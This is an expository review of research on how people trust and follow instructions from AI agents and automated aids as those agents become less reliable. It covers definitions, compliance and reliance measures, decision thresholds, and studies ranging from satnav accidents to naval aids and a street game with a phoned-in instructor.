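# Trust in and compliance with AI agents' instructions when the agents become less reliable

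## Agents that give instructions, and what trust, compliance and reliability mean

For most of the history of computing, people have given commands and machines have executed them. With satellite navigation, the driver enters a destination, but the device then plans the route and gives instructions for the driver to follow. In *Team Reactions to Voiced Agent Instructions in a Pervasive Game*, Moran, Pantidi and colleagues (2013) call this a role reversal. They expected it to matter most in fast, complicated work such as disaster response, where software can handle more information than a person can. They studied it with a street game in which a software agent phoned instructions to the players.

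An AI agent, here, is a program or robot that acts with some independence on a person's behalf. Such agents now give people instructions by voice, in chat and through robots. Researchers study how far people trust these agents, how far they follow the instructions, and how both change when an agent starts to make more mistakes. The research began in human factors, the engineering study of how people operate machines, and has since turned to people who take advice from language models.

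In *Teleoperated Humans*, Kaufman (2026) describes following an AI agent's instructions to get a music app into Apple's Mac App Store. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked out what the submission required, modified the app and wrote numbered steps for him, such as opening a page, clicking the blue plus sign and selecting one option rather than another. Kaufman recorded a demonstration video, registered as a developer and clicked where the steps indicated. He did not try to learn the process and watched only loosely for anything dumb. Apple accepted the app on the first attempt.

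Some agents also hire the people they instruct. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people for physical jobs. One agent helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

Moran and colleagues distinguish instructions of this kind from recommendations. Most earlier agents explained, diagnosed or suggested, and left the person to decide what to do. An instruction specifies the action, but the person can still refuse, so the same questions about trust and obedience arise for both instructions and recommendations.

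In many cases, people would have done better to refuse a navigation device's instructions. For *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) gathered 158 news stories, each about a separate catastrophic incident in which a navigation device played a part. In one, a tourist drove a rental car across a beach and into the Atlantic. In another, someone in Belgium set out for a nearby train station and arrived in Croatia. Missing data about roads, such as their surface type, contributed to more than 24% of the incidents. The collection cannot show how often drivers obey bad directions, because drivers who ignore them don't make the news. It does show that some people keep following directions long after what they can see through the windscreen should have stopped them.

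### Trust, compliance and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they could be harmed. Much of this research uses that definition. The agent may be a machine or another person. The definition excludes situations that lack either uncertainty or possible harm. A driver on her own street doesn't need to trust the satnav because she knows the way, and someone playing with a route planner on the sofa has nothing to lose. The goals also have to be the person's own. A courier hired through RentAHuman may trust an agent to pay, but have no opinion on whether its beer order makes sense.

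The management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, which makes it an intention. Some researchers equate trust with the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See called it an attitude, based on a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Separating trust from behaviour matters because, if trust simply meant following instructions, a driver who obeyed the satnav because she was late and had no map would trust it by definition, and nobody could ask whether trust had anything to do with her obedience.

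*Trust Us*, a conference paper on trust in AI, connects the rival definitions by treating trust as an attitude. A person weighs that attitude against the risk they perceive, and then forms an intention to depend on the agent or not. On this account, a driver can trust her satnav as much in January as in July and still decline its mountain shortcut in January because she perceives more risk.

Compliance, the behaviour at the end of that sequence, means doing what the agent instructs or recommends. Reliance means depending on the agent more generally, which includes leaving its work unchecked and taking no action while it is silent. Kaufman complied when he clicked the blue plus sign, and he relied on Claude Code when he let it rework his app without watching closely. An observer can record both behaviours, but trust is an internal state that researchers have to ask about or infer.

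People who study alarms and warnings use "compliance" and "reliance" more narrowly, which confuses anyone who reads across the fields. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, divided responses to a warning system into these two types. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, explain that in this tradition compliance means acting when the aid signals, and reliance means not acting when it doesn't, on the assumption that no signal means all is well. For example, a family complies with a carbon monoxide alarm by leaving the house when it sounds and relies on it by sleeping when it doesn't.

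The narrow terms "compliance" and "reliance" are useful because an alarm can err in two ways, by sounding when there is no danger or by staying silent when there is some. Drnec and colleagues associate false alarms mainly with a loss of compliance, as people start to check each alarm before they act, and misses with a loss of reliance, as people start to monitor the situation themselves. Silence from an agent that gives instructions can also act as an instruction. A satnav that is silent for ten miles is in effect telling the driver to stay on the road, and if it has lost its signal, the driver may find out late.

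Instructions can also backfire. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* gives formulas for both compliance and "reactance", in which a warning makes a person less likely to take the action they need to take.

### Reliability, calibration and the four outcomes

An agent's reliability is the share of its instructions or recommendations that are correct. If a satnav gives 100 directions and 95 are right, its reliability is 95%. Perceived reliability is the share that the user believes to be correct. A driver who noticed only two of the five mistakes would put it at 98%, and one who is still angry about a missed flight might put it at 70%. For an alarm, the closest equivalent to reliability is positive predictive value, the probability that a hazard exists when the alarm sounds. A separate measure is needed for how often the alarm is correct when it stays silent.

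Calibration is the match between a user's trust or compliance and the agent's reliability. Lee and See call it overtrust when a person's trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. They also define resolution as how finely trust distinguishes between better and worse systems. Someone whose trust falls only from nine out of ten to eight when the agent's reliability halves has poor resolution, even if their trust was perfectly calibrated at the start.

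An instruction can be right or wrong, and a person who has understood it can follow or reject it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The person follows it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The instruction is right** | Appropriate compliance | Underreliance |
| **The instruction is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance is following the agent when it is wrong. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes a steep gravel road near Herisau, Switzerland, where cars and delivery trucks looking for a residential street keep getting stranded. The road is off limits to vehicles, but the drivers follow the satnav instead of the signs. Underreliance, which gets less news coverage, is rejecting the agent when it is right, as when a driver ignores a good detour and sits in the traffic jam.

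Older work on automation uses the related terms misuse, for inappropriate use of a system, and disuse, for refusal to use it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, give automation bias as an example of misuse. People with this bias rely on a system's recommendation and neglect information that contradicts it. Their example of disuse is algorithm aversion, a scepticism towards algorithms as such.

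Overreliance, defined this way, describes what happened with one instruction, and a user can overrely without being foolish. A person who follows every instruction from an agent that is right 95 times in 100 will overrely five times, but if nothing distinguishes the five bad instructions in advance, that may be the best anyone could do.

The word "right" also needs care, because a recommendation can meet the tool's criterion and still lead to harm. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a thunderstorm approaching. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The recommendation was correct and the hiker complied, so the case belongs in the top left cell of the table, although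 the hiker would not call the recommendation right.

Benk and Sokol conclude from this that calibration assumes someone can say what the correct answer was. That holds for well-defined problems but not for many real decisions, where the person may not yet have settled what they want. They complain that experimenters often avoid this difficulty by turning messy decisions into tidy ones. The complaint seems fair, and it limits how far results from tidy tasks carry over. But the four outcomes still apply to a large class of instructions that are either right or wrong, such as directions to a station.

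People usually judge an instruction by its outcome, but luck can make a correct instruction turn out badly or a wrong one turn out well. Even a user who pays close attention therefore gets only a noisy estimate of the agent's reliability from experience.

### How an agent becomes less reliable

Reliability can decline gradually, even when the agent itself does not change. A satnav whose owner never updates the map becomes slightly less reliable with every new roundabout and one-way street.

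Reliability can also drop suddenly, for instance after an update. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a case in which some users complained that responses had become worse. After about a month of investigation, the company traced the complaints to three separate changes. One altered how much reasoning Claude Code did by default, another was a caching optimization that dropped earlier reasoning, and the third changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its model) to make answers less wordy. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the interface through which outside developers reach the models directly. Anthropic had resolved all three by April 20. Worse responses do not necessarily mean a smaller share of correct instructions, but the case shows that an agent can deteriorate while keeping the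 same name, and for only some of its users.

An agent can also become less reliable on only one kind of task. A navigation device may stay excellent on motorways while its data on unpaved roads becomes outdated. An overall reliability figure hides this kind of decline. For example, an agent that is right 98% of the time on every task might fall to 50% on a task that makes up a tenth of its work. Its overall reliability would still be about 93%, even though half its instructions on that task would be wrong.

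Whether a user's trust can follow such changes depends on what Lee and See call specificity. Trust with high functional specificity attaches to particular functions of a system, so a driver might trust the device on motorways but doubt it on farm tracks. When functional specificity is low, trust reflects the system as a whole. The driver then either keeps trusting the device on farm tracks because it worked on motorways, or stops trusting it anywhere after one failure on a farm track. Temporal specificity applies the same idea to time. When it is high, trust follows momentary changes in what the system can do, and when it is low, trust follows only long-term changes.

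Users often cannot see the decline in reliability, although all of the above assumes that they can. Some errors are obvious, such as a dead end where the device showed a through road. But a driver sent on a slower route arrives safely and never learns that a faster one existed. Whether users can see an error depends on what they already know and on outcome feedback, which is information they receive after a decision about what the correct answer was. Kaufman, who had made no effort to understand App Store submissions, would have had trouble spotting a wrong step until Apple rejected the app.

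Sometimes feedback comes too late to be useful. Ducker's *Trust your gut if GPS route seems sketchy* describes the death of a man in Hickory, North Carolina, who was driving home at night from his daughter's birthday party. His navigation program directed him over a bridge that had collapsed several years earlier. The bridge had no markings or barricade, and he drove off the edge and drowned. Lawyers acting for him contend that the company behind the program ignored many corrections from local users, so the information never reached him.

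### From reliability to trust to compliance

Much thinking about these agents assumes that when an agent makes more mistakes, the user trusts it less and so does less of what it says. If this held consistently, a decline in reliability would be partly self-correcting, since people would stop following a bad agent before it did much damage. Designers would also have an obvious way to influence compliance, by changing how much users trust the agent. According to Drnec and colleagues, the traditional view in the field is that users make appropriate decisions once their trust is calibrated.

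An agent can become less reliable without losing the user's trust. If the user doesn't notice its mistakes, or blames them on bad luck or on misreading the instruction, perceived reliability stays the same. Even a user who sees the mistakes may go on trusting the agent, because trust doesn't depend only on reliability. Lee and See list three bases for trust: performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Reliability is part of performance. Someone who also believes that the method is sound and the makers well-intentioned has reasons for trust that a run of errors does not directly affect, and Lee and See expect trust with several bases to be sturdier than trust with one.

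Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". A person may distrust an agent but obey it because there is no time to check or no alternative, or may trust it but overrule it because they have more confidence in their own judgement. In *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) add that workload and risk also affect whether people act on their trust, and note that the strength of the relationship between people's trust ratings and their behaviour varies widely. Drnec and colleagues argue that a given level of trust does not correspond to any one behaviour, and that researchers who want to predict what people will do should study the decision itself.

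## How trust and compliance are measured, and how much compliance is warranted

### Questionnaires and sliders

Since trust is an attitude, researchers mostly measure it by asking people. In one popular questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, people rate twelve statements about a particular system on a seven-point scale. Some are favourable, such as that the system is reliable, and others are suspicious, such as that it is deceptive. The researcher reverses the scores on the suspicious statements and then averages all twelve.

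A twelve-question trust survey is too long to repeat after every instruction, so people usually complete it once, at the end. The single score doesn't show whether trust changed during the task. A middling score could come from someone who trusted the agent moderately throughout, or from someone who trusted it completely until it sent them the wrong way near the end. Averaging the answers also combines different opinions, so a user who finds an agent honest but incompetent can get the same score as one who finds it capable but sinister.

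Researchers who want to follow trust over time often ask a single question repeatedly, for example by having the user move a slider between 0 and 100 after every few instructions. The ratings show when trust changed, but not whether the user now doubts the agent's competence, its method or its makers. Two people who trust the agent equally may also give different ratings, such as 60 and 80, so a change in one person's rating is more informative than a difference between two people's. Asking may also affect the result, because somebody who has to report every minute how much they trust an agent has a reason to look for mistakes they would otherwise have missed.

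Other questionnaires measure how trusting a person is in general, before they have met the agent. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) examine one of these, the Disposition to Trust Inventory, in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*. The inventory also has 12 items, but they concern other people, as in "Most people are honest in their dealings with others." Its creators designed it to study online shopping and checked it against what shoppers said they would do rather than what they did. Gurney and colleagues found many studies that used the inventory with AI systems but none that validated it for that purpose.

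### Compliance when the agent is right and when it is wrong

Overall compliance is the share of all instructions that the user follows:

$$C = \frac{\text{instructions followed}}{\text{instructions given}}$$

A researcher who knows which instructions were right can calculate the same share separately for the right and the wrong ones:

$$C_{\text{right}} = \frac{\text{right instructions followed}}{\text{right instructions given}} \qquad C_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\text{wrong instructions followed}}{\text{wrong instructions given}}$$

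$C_{\text{wrong}}$ is the rate of overreliance, and $1 - C_{\text{right}}$ is the rate of underreliance. If $r$ is the agent's reliability, overall compliance is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often each kind of instruction occurs:

$$C = r \, C_{\text{right}} + (1 - r) \, C_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose an agent gives 100 instructions, 90 of them right, and the user follows 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Now suppose the agent's reliability falls to 60% but both of those rates stay the same.

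| | Reliability 90% | Reliability 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Right instructions followed | 81 of 90 | 54 of 60 |
| Wrong instructions followed | 7 of 10 | 28 of 40 |
| Overall compliance | 88% | 82% |

The number of harmful cases, in which the user follows a wrong instruction, has quadrupled from 7 to 28, but overall compliance has fallen by only six points. The user has not adapted at all, yet the fall could lead a researcher to think she had become more careful. Compliance fell because she has always followed right instructions somewhat more often than wrong ones, and the agent now gives fewer right ones.

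The size of this spurious fall is the drop in reliability multiplied by the gap between the two rates, or 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If a user followed right and wrong instructions equally often, overall compliance would not change however unreliable the agent became. A second user who followed all 60 right instructions and 22 of the 40 wrong ones would also have an overall compliance of 82%, despite following more right instructions and fewer wrong ones than the first user. A study of declining reliability therefore needs to report both rates. This is easy in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides which instructions are wrong, but much harder on the road.

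### Separating compliance from agreement

Even the two separate rates can mislead, because a person may do what the agent says without being influenced by it. A driver who was going to turn left anyway will turn left when the satnav tells her to.

This problem affects *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019), a study of airport security. Certified screeners and students searched X-ray images for guns and knives, and half of each group had an automated aid that flagged suspicious bags. The aid was 75% reliable. It sometimes flagged a harmless bag or pointed at the wrong object, but it never missed a bag with a weapon. Chavaillaz and colleagues measured compliance in the narrower sense used in research on alarms, as the share of flagged bags that the person also rejected. The screeners complied more than the students,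 although both groups reported similar trust on the scale of Jian and colleagues. Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected the students to comply more because they knew less.

Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners used the aid to confirm decisions based on their own expertise. If so, part of their measured compliance occurred because the screener and the aid had each detected the same knife. A skilled screener who never looked at the aid would also have scored well on this measure.

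The usual remedy is to have people answer first, then show them the agent's answer and let them revise. The switch rate counts only the cases in which the agent could have changed something:

$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{cases in which the user changes to the agent's answer}}{\text{cases in which user and agent first disagree}}$$

For answers that are quantities, such as a price or a sum to invest, researchers use the weight of advice:

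$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Someone who plans to invest $40, gets advice to invest $80 and settles on $50 has moved a quarter of the way to the advice, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, and negative when the person moves away from the advice. A mean weight of 0.5 can come from everyone moving halfway toward the advice, or from half the group adopting it and half ignoring it.

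Neither measure takes account of whether the advice was any good. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that do:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the user switches to the agent's right answer}}{\text{cases in which the user is first wrong and the agent is right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the user keeps their own right answer}}{\text{cases in which the user is first right and the agent is wrong}}$$

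A user with perfect judgement would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A user who always defers to the agent would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and a user who never defers would score the reverse.

In a hypothetical set of 100 decisions with two options each, a user would be right 70 times alone and the agent is right 80 times. They disagree in 30 cases, with the agent right in 20 and the user in 10. The user switches to the agent's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where the agent is right and in 3 of the 10 where it is wrong. Her relative AI reliance is therefore 60% (12 of 20), her relative self-reliance is 70% (7 of 10) and her switch rate is 50% (15 of 30). She gains 12 right answers by switching and loses 3, so she ends with 79.

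Suppose the agent then deteriorates until it is right only 50 times, and that it is right in 10 disagreements and the user in 30. If her habits stay the same, she switches correctly 6 times and wrongly 9 times. Her switch rate falls to 37.5% even though she has not adapted, and she ends with 67 right answers, fewer than she would have had alone. The switch rate therefore has the same defect as overall compliance. The two relative measures stay at 60% and 70%, correctly showing that her habits have not changed.

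Measures that start from a person's first answer also work better for a radiologist or an investor than for someone following a satnav through an unfamiliar city, who has no first answer to record. If researchers ask for one, the agent's instruction becomes a second opinion, and people may defend their own view more firmly once they have committed to it.

### When a user should follow the agent

How much compliance is warranted depends on how well the user could do without the agent. The simplest case is a decision between two options, where both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the user has nothing to go on except the agent's answer and their own. Let $a$ be the probability that the agent is right and $h$ the probability that the user is right, and suppose that their errors are independent.

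When the two agree, there is nothing to decide. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two options. The agent is right and the human wrong with probability $a(1-h)$, and the human is right and the agent wrong with probability $h(1-a)$. Given a disagreement, the chance that the agent is right is therefore

$$p = \frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + h(1-a)}$$

The user should follow the agent if $p$ is greater than one half, which requires $a(1-h) > h(1-a)$. Both sides contain the term $-ah$. Removing it leaves

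$$a > h$$

When a user and an agent disagree, the user should follow the agent if it is more accurate than she is, and otherwise keep her own answer. If the user is right 70% of the time and the agent 90%, the agent is right in 79% of their disagreements. She should follow it in all of them, not just 79%, because she has no way of knowing which ones it gets wrong.

If the agent's reliability falls from 90% to 75%, it is still right in 56% of its disagreements with this user, so she should comply as much as before. At 60% it is right in only 39%, and she should stop giving way altogether. Warranted compliance therefore stays the same until the agent's accuracy falls below the user's own, then drops abruptly. An experimenter who sees no change in compliance after a fall in reliability can't call it a failure to adapt without knowing how well the users would have done alone.

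Overall compliance also does not drop to zero at that point. If this user completely ignored an agent that is right 60% of the time, she would still give the same answer as the agent in 54% of cases (both right in 42%, both wrong in 12%).

The threshold for following the agent does not depend on the assumption that errors are independent. People and agents often find the same cases hard, so they are wrong together more often than independence would predict, but they do not disagree in those cases. If both are right with probability $b$, the agent alone is right with probability $a - b$ and the human alone with probability $h - b$, so which of them is right more often when they disagree still depends on whether $a$ exceeds $h$. Correlated errors do change how often the two disagree and how lopsided the disagreements are.

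Unequal costs do move it. Let $W$ be the cost of following a wrong instruction and $R$ the cost of rejecting a right one. The user should then follow only if

$$p > \frac{W}{W + R}$$

If following a wrong instruction is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the agent has to be right in more than 90% of disagreements to be worth following. The 90% agent above is right in only 79% of them, so it is no longer worth following. A driver who sees no road beyond a bridge should stop even if her satnav has been right all year, since stopping for a sound bridge would delay her by only a few minutes.

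The relevant accuracies are also those for the kind of case at hand. A driver may be worse than the satnav in general but better on the streets around her house. If she can tell the two situations apart, she should apply the rule to each separately, following the satnav across town and ignoring it near home. In this way, a person and an agent can do better together than either would alone. For the same reason, when an agent has deteriorated on one kind of task, people should reject its instructions only on that kind of task.

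### Probability matching

When people face uncertain choices, they often pick each option about as often as it turns out to be right, which psychologists call probability matching. In a classic laboratory task, one of two lights comes on at random, the left one 70% of the time. The best strategy is to bet on the left light every time, yet many people bet on it in about 70% of trials. Someone who did the same with an agent that is right 90% of the time would follow 90% of its instructions.

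A user who follows only 90% of the instructions from an agent that is right 90% of the time gets fewer answers right than if she followed them all, provided she has no view of her own and picks at random which to reject. This is true even though matching compliance to reliability sounds reasonable. In a task with two options, she follows on average 81 of the 90 right instructions in every 100 and rejects one of the 10 wrong ones. That gives her 82 right answers, compared with 90 if she had followed every instruction.

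Talk of calibrated compliance can involve the same confusion. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), which studies an aid for avoiding collisions at sea, describes the goal as raising compliance closer to the aid's reliability of 87.5%. A user who follows every right instruction and rejects every wrong one would comply exactly 87.5% of the time. So would a user who rejects one instruction in eight at random, but in a task with two options she would be right only 78% of the time. A user's belief about how often an agent is right should match its reliability, but matching her rate of compliance to it is a good target only if she can tell good instructions from bad. If she can't, she should follow all of them or, if she is more accurate than the agent, keep to her own answer.

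### How well stated trust predicts compliance

Pharmer and colleagues tested 72 psychology students online in their first experiment. Each student steered a ship through 40 encounters with another vessel. Sixteen seconds into each encounter, an aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student had eight seconds to pause the scenario and choose. The ship had to turn in 32 encounters, and in four of those the aid recommended the wrong direction. The students knew the aid was imperfect but not how imperfect. They got a score after every encounter, and at the end they rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale.

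Trust and compliance correlated at 0.45, so about 20% of the variation in students' compliance (the correlation squared) was associated with variation in their trust. The correlation was higher in the second experiment, in which 56 students used an aid that was right on 75% of turns. It was 0.59 (35% of the variation) among students who also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation, and 0.67 (45%) among those who didn't.

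Students who trusted the aid more tended to follow it more, though with many exceptions. The correlation may be weak partly because of the measurements. A single question at the end of a session is a crude measure of trust. If only 70% of the variation in each measure reflected real differences between people, a true correlation of 0.64 would be measured as 0.45. Compliance may also have produced some of the trust. Students rated the aid after using it, and those who had followed a mostly good aid had good results to look back on.

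Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which pooled experiments that measured both trust and dependence on automation. Trust and dependence were not significantly correlated across individuals, and changes in reliability affected trust more than twice as much as they affected dependence. The correlations from the ship experiments are therefore at the high end of what researchers have found.

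The students' prior knowledge of steering also affected their compliance. Before the task, they had learned a rule of the sea that favours turning right, to pass behind the other ship. In the first experiment, they followed correct advice to turn right 82% of the time and correct advice to turn left only 61% of the time, although both came from the same aid with the same reputation.

The students in that experiment could barely tell good advice from bad. They followed 72% of the correct turn recommendations and 68% of the wrong ones. At those rates, the formula for overall compliance barely changes with reliability, giving 71.5% for the actual aid and 70% for a useless one that was wrong half the time. In the second experiment, the gap between the rates for correct and wrong recommendations was wider, at 75% against 57%.

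The second experiment also varied how hard the encounters were. The aid made no mistakes on the easy ones and was wrong on 41% of the hardest, while compliance fell from 81% on the easy ones to 64% on the hardest. Pharmer and colleagues infer that the mistakes reduced trust and that lower trust reduced compliance. But they asked about trust only once, after the last encounter, so the ratings cannot show whether trust fell on the hard ones. They also mention that the students may have complied less because they were overconfident in their own judgement on difficult problems.

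A different naval task produced figures that look much better at first sight. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 people moved a ship around a screen and tried to work out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing them. From the sixth move onward, an aid highlighted the most likely suspect. The aid was right 87% of the time, and people chose the highlighted ship at the same rate.

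These users were perfectly calibrated in their overall compliance, but they followed the aid in 71% of the cases in which it was wrong and, the formula implies, in only about 89% of the cases in which it was right. They identified the hostile ship and its behaviour correctly in 75% of the aided trials, while the aid was right in 87%. People get only about half of these problems right without help, so these users would have done better to accept the highlighted ship far more readily.

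Patton and colleagues note that a pure probability matcher would also have followed the aid 87% of the time when it was wrong. People followed it only 71% of the time in those cases, which suggests that they sometimes noticed a mistake and overruled it. When they did follow it, they may not have been obeying blindly. The aid went wrong when a harmless ship moved like a hostile one, and such a ship could also fool someone who was ignoring the aid. The researchers didn't record people's answers before they saw the aid's advice, so we can't tell whether people obeyed the aid or made the same mistake themselves.

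The researchers also raised trust experimentally, which gives better evidence than a correlation on whether trust drives compliance. A random half of the participants saw a short explanation with each recommendation, such as how many of the last 15 moves had looked like shadowing. They rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for the others. Their compliance was 88%, compared with 86%, a difference well within chance. A larger increase in trust might still have affected compliance, since this increase was modest and compliance was already too high to rise much. But a designer who measured only trust would have concluded that the explanations worked, without seeing that compliance had barely changed.

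### Predicting compliance from earlier behaviour

Past behaviour may be a better guide to compliance than attitudes are. Gurney and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in which a robot advised people whether they needed protective gear before they entered a series of buildings. They compared the Disposition to Trust Inventory with records of behaviour, the simplest of which was whether a person followed the robot's first recommendation.

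The inventory did not predict compliance in two of the datasets. In the third, contrary to expectation, each additional point on the scale went with about 5% less compliance, or roughly two more buildings in which the person ignored the robot. The inventory did not predict the first choice in any of the three datasets, although it was designed for early encounters.

The first choice, by contrast, helped to predict later compliance in all three datasets. In the third, people who followed the first recommendation complied nearly 12% more in the remaining 44 buildings. The choice people made just after the robot's first mistake predicted later compliance even better, with a difference of nearly 19%. The results were weaker in the second dataset, where the models fitted poorly and compliance over the whole first mission did not predict later compliance.

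These findings are stronger evidence against one questionnaire than against trust as a predictor of compliance. The inventory measures only general beliefs about people, such as whether most of them keep their promises, and not whether someone believes this robot can detect a chemical hazard. A question about the robot itself might have worked better, as the single question did in the ship experiments. The first choice predicts later choices but doesn't explain them. Someone may follow the first recommendation because they trust the robot, because they are cautious or because putting on the gear seems less trouble than arguing, and any of these would probably still be true at the next building.

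### Preferring human advice and following AI advice

People's general opinions of AI also poorly predict how much it influences them. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso asked whether algorithm aversion affects how people use advice once they have it. A poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two experiments, with 138 and 578 people. Participants first said which kind of adviser they preferred, then played an investment game for real money over 32 or 26 rounds, with advice from either an AI or a human.

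*Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), describes three experiments with more than 1,250 people that two psychologists had published by November 2026. Participants studied investment options and made a provisional investment. A randomly assigned adviser, human or AI, then gave a recommendation, and participants could change the sum. Most participants said they would rather have advice from a human, but in all three experiments AI advice moved decisions about as much as human advice did.

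In one of the experiments, the less people trusted AI, the more they wanted a human adviser, but low trust did not make them less responsive to the AI's recommendations. According to Antipov, the researchers suggest that people may dislike the technology for reasons that have little to do with a particular piece of advice. For example, someone who worries about what AI will do to jobs can still think that a suggestion to invest less in a risky fund makes sense.

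Outside the laboratory, people who distrust AI can avoid asking it, so their distrust may well reduce its influence on them. Random assignment removed that choice in the experiments. Participants were in a position like that of an employee whose company has installed an agent, or a customer who wanted a person but reached a chatbot. The researchers did not test whether the AI's advice was accurate or profitable, so the results measure its influence but cannot separate appropriate compliance from overreliance.

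In an experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better, so the choice had a right answer. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers, who had a financial incentive, also steered people toward the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively. In the City St George's experiments, humans and AI had equal influence. The results may differ because the chatbot could argue its case and answer objections rather than only give a recommendation.

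Greubel and colleagues also told some participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. This did not reduce the chatbot's influence, although on Lee and See's account it should weaken trust based on the system's purpose.

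## How people and teams decide whether to follow a spoken instruction

### The Cargo game

Moran and colleagues studied a street game in which an agent gave only correct instructions, yet many players ignored them or suspected a trick. Because the agent's reliability never varied, the game is useful for studying what else affects whether people follow an instruction.

SlingShot, a company that makes street games, developed the game, called Cargo, with the researchers for a festival in a British city. Teams of six to eight players tried to get one of their members, known as the Cargo, out of the city before the police caught them. To escape, they needed credits, which they collected by swiping a card at game stations. The 14 stations were in pubs, cafes, bookshops and art galleries across an area of about 600 by 300 metres. The players had to work out which stations were live and gave credits,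 and which were dead and wiped out a player's total.

Players had help from the Instructor, a program that phoned them and read messages in a synthetic voice, repeating each one until the player hung up. The rules said only that the calls would contain useful information and that using it would be vital. When a player checked in at a live station, the Instructor usually phoned to recommend another one, saying there were "a lot of points to be had" there. If the player checked in somewhere else, the Instructor pointed out the ignored advice in its next call and asked, "Do you not trust me", followed by the player's full name. The Instructor never recommended a dead station but often sent members of the same team to different live ones.

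The game ran twice, for an hour each time, with 71 players in the first session and 41 in the second. The system made 1,310 calls, or nearly 12 per player. One researcher followed and filmed each of four teams, and the researchers interviewed some players afterwards. The findings rest mainly on those films, which cover at most 32 players, with the server logs as support. Moran and colleagues report no overall compliance rate and had no comparison group. Cargo can therefore show how players reached their decisions, but not how often each consideration determined the decision.

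### From the phone call to the decision

Players first had to hear the instruction, which was hard on a noisy street with a synthetic voice. One player thought the message was about "Dalgo Place". She passed the phone to a teammate, who worked out that the Instructor was asking why she hadn't gone to a venue called Photographique. Another player said after a call that the Instructor was lying, because it had said that the whole team had lost its points. The system contained no such message, and the closest was a call saying that one player had lost their credits.

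Users can't tell a correct instruction they misheard from a wrong one. If an agent is always right but the user mishears one message in ten, the instructions the user hears are right only about 90% of the time, and the user may well blame the agent for the errors.

Each call also reached only one person, although the team usually made the decision. Three of the four filmed teams were close-knit, probably because several members already knew each other. Players on those teams tended to step aside, listen once, and then walk back while the message repeated to tell the others or put the phone on speaker. If everyone was running, the others heard the news late. On the fourth team, some players turned their backs to take calls and kept all or part of what they heard to themselves, even when teammates asked. Some calls gave players a reason to be secretive, such as the one saying that a player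 on the team had enough points to finish the game alone. Secrecy could also be a good tactic against outsiders, as when one Cargo told his teammates about his role two at a time and in a low voice so that neither the police nor rival teams would find out.

After hearing an instruction, players tried to work out whether the Instructor was helping them or setting a trap. They had little to go on, so they formed an opinion of it from the first few calls and used that to interpret later ones. Some concluded from the conflicting destinations that it wanted to split them up. The repeated calls also made it seem pushy, and one player found it "a bit too insistent". When one team got the call saying the game was over and they had lost, they considered not going to the final meeting point in case that was a trick too.

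In Lee and See's terms, these players doubted the agent's purpose more than its performance. Their suspicion made sense because they were playing a game about escaping from the police, with stations that could ruin them, and nobody had properly introduced the caller. People who take directions from a robot in a fire have less reason to suspect that it is deceiving them.

The team then negotiated, and much of the discussion was about what would happen if they disobeyed. Players who had received the reproachful call wondered whether there was a penalty for swiping in the wrong order, or whether the calls would stop. Teams that believed the Instructor split into small groups, visited their assigned stations and met again at the next one. Some players went with the team to a station but didn't swipe their cards there, because the Instructor had sent them somewhere else. They avoided another telling-off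 but missed out on the points.

One team set up an experiment to compare what happened when one player followed every instruction and the others checked in wherever they liked. They had already noticed that disobedient players got told off but kept their points. The test could have detected a penalty for disobedience, but there was none beyond the phone call. The instructions protected players from dead stations, which the team would not have discovered until a disobedient player walked into one.

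### Why players ignored correct instructions

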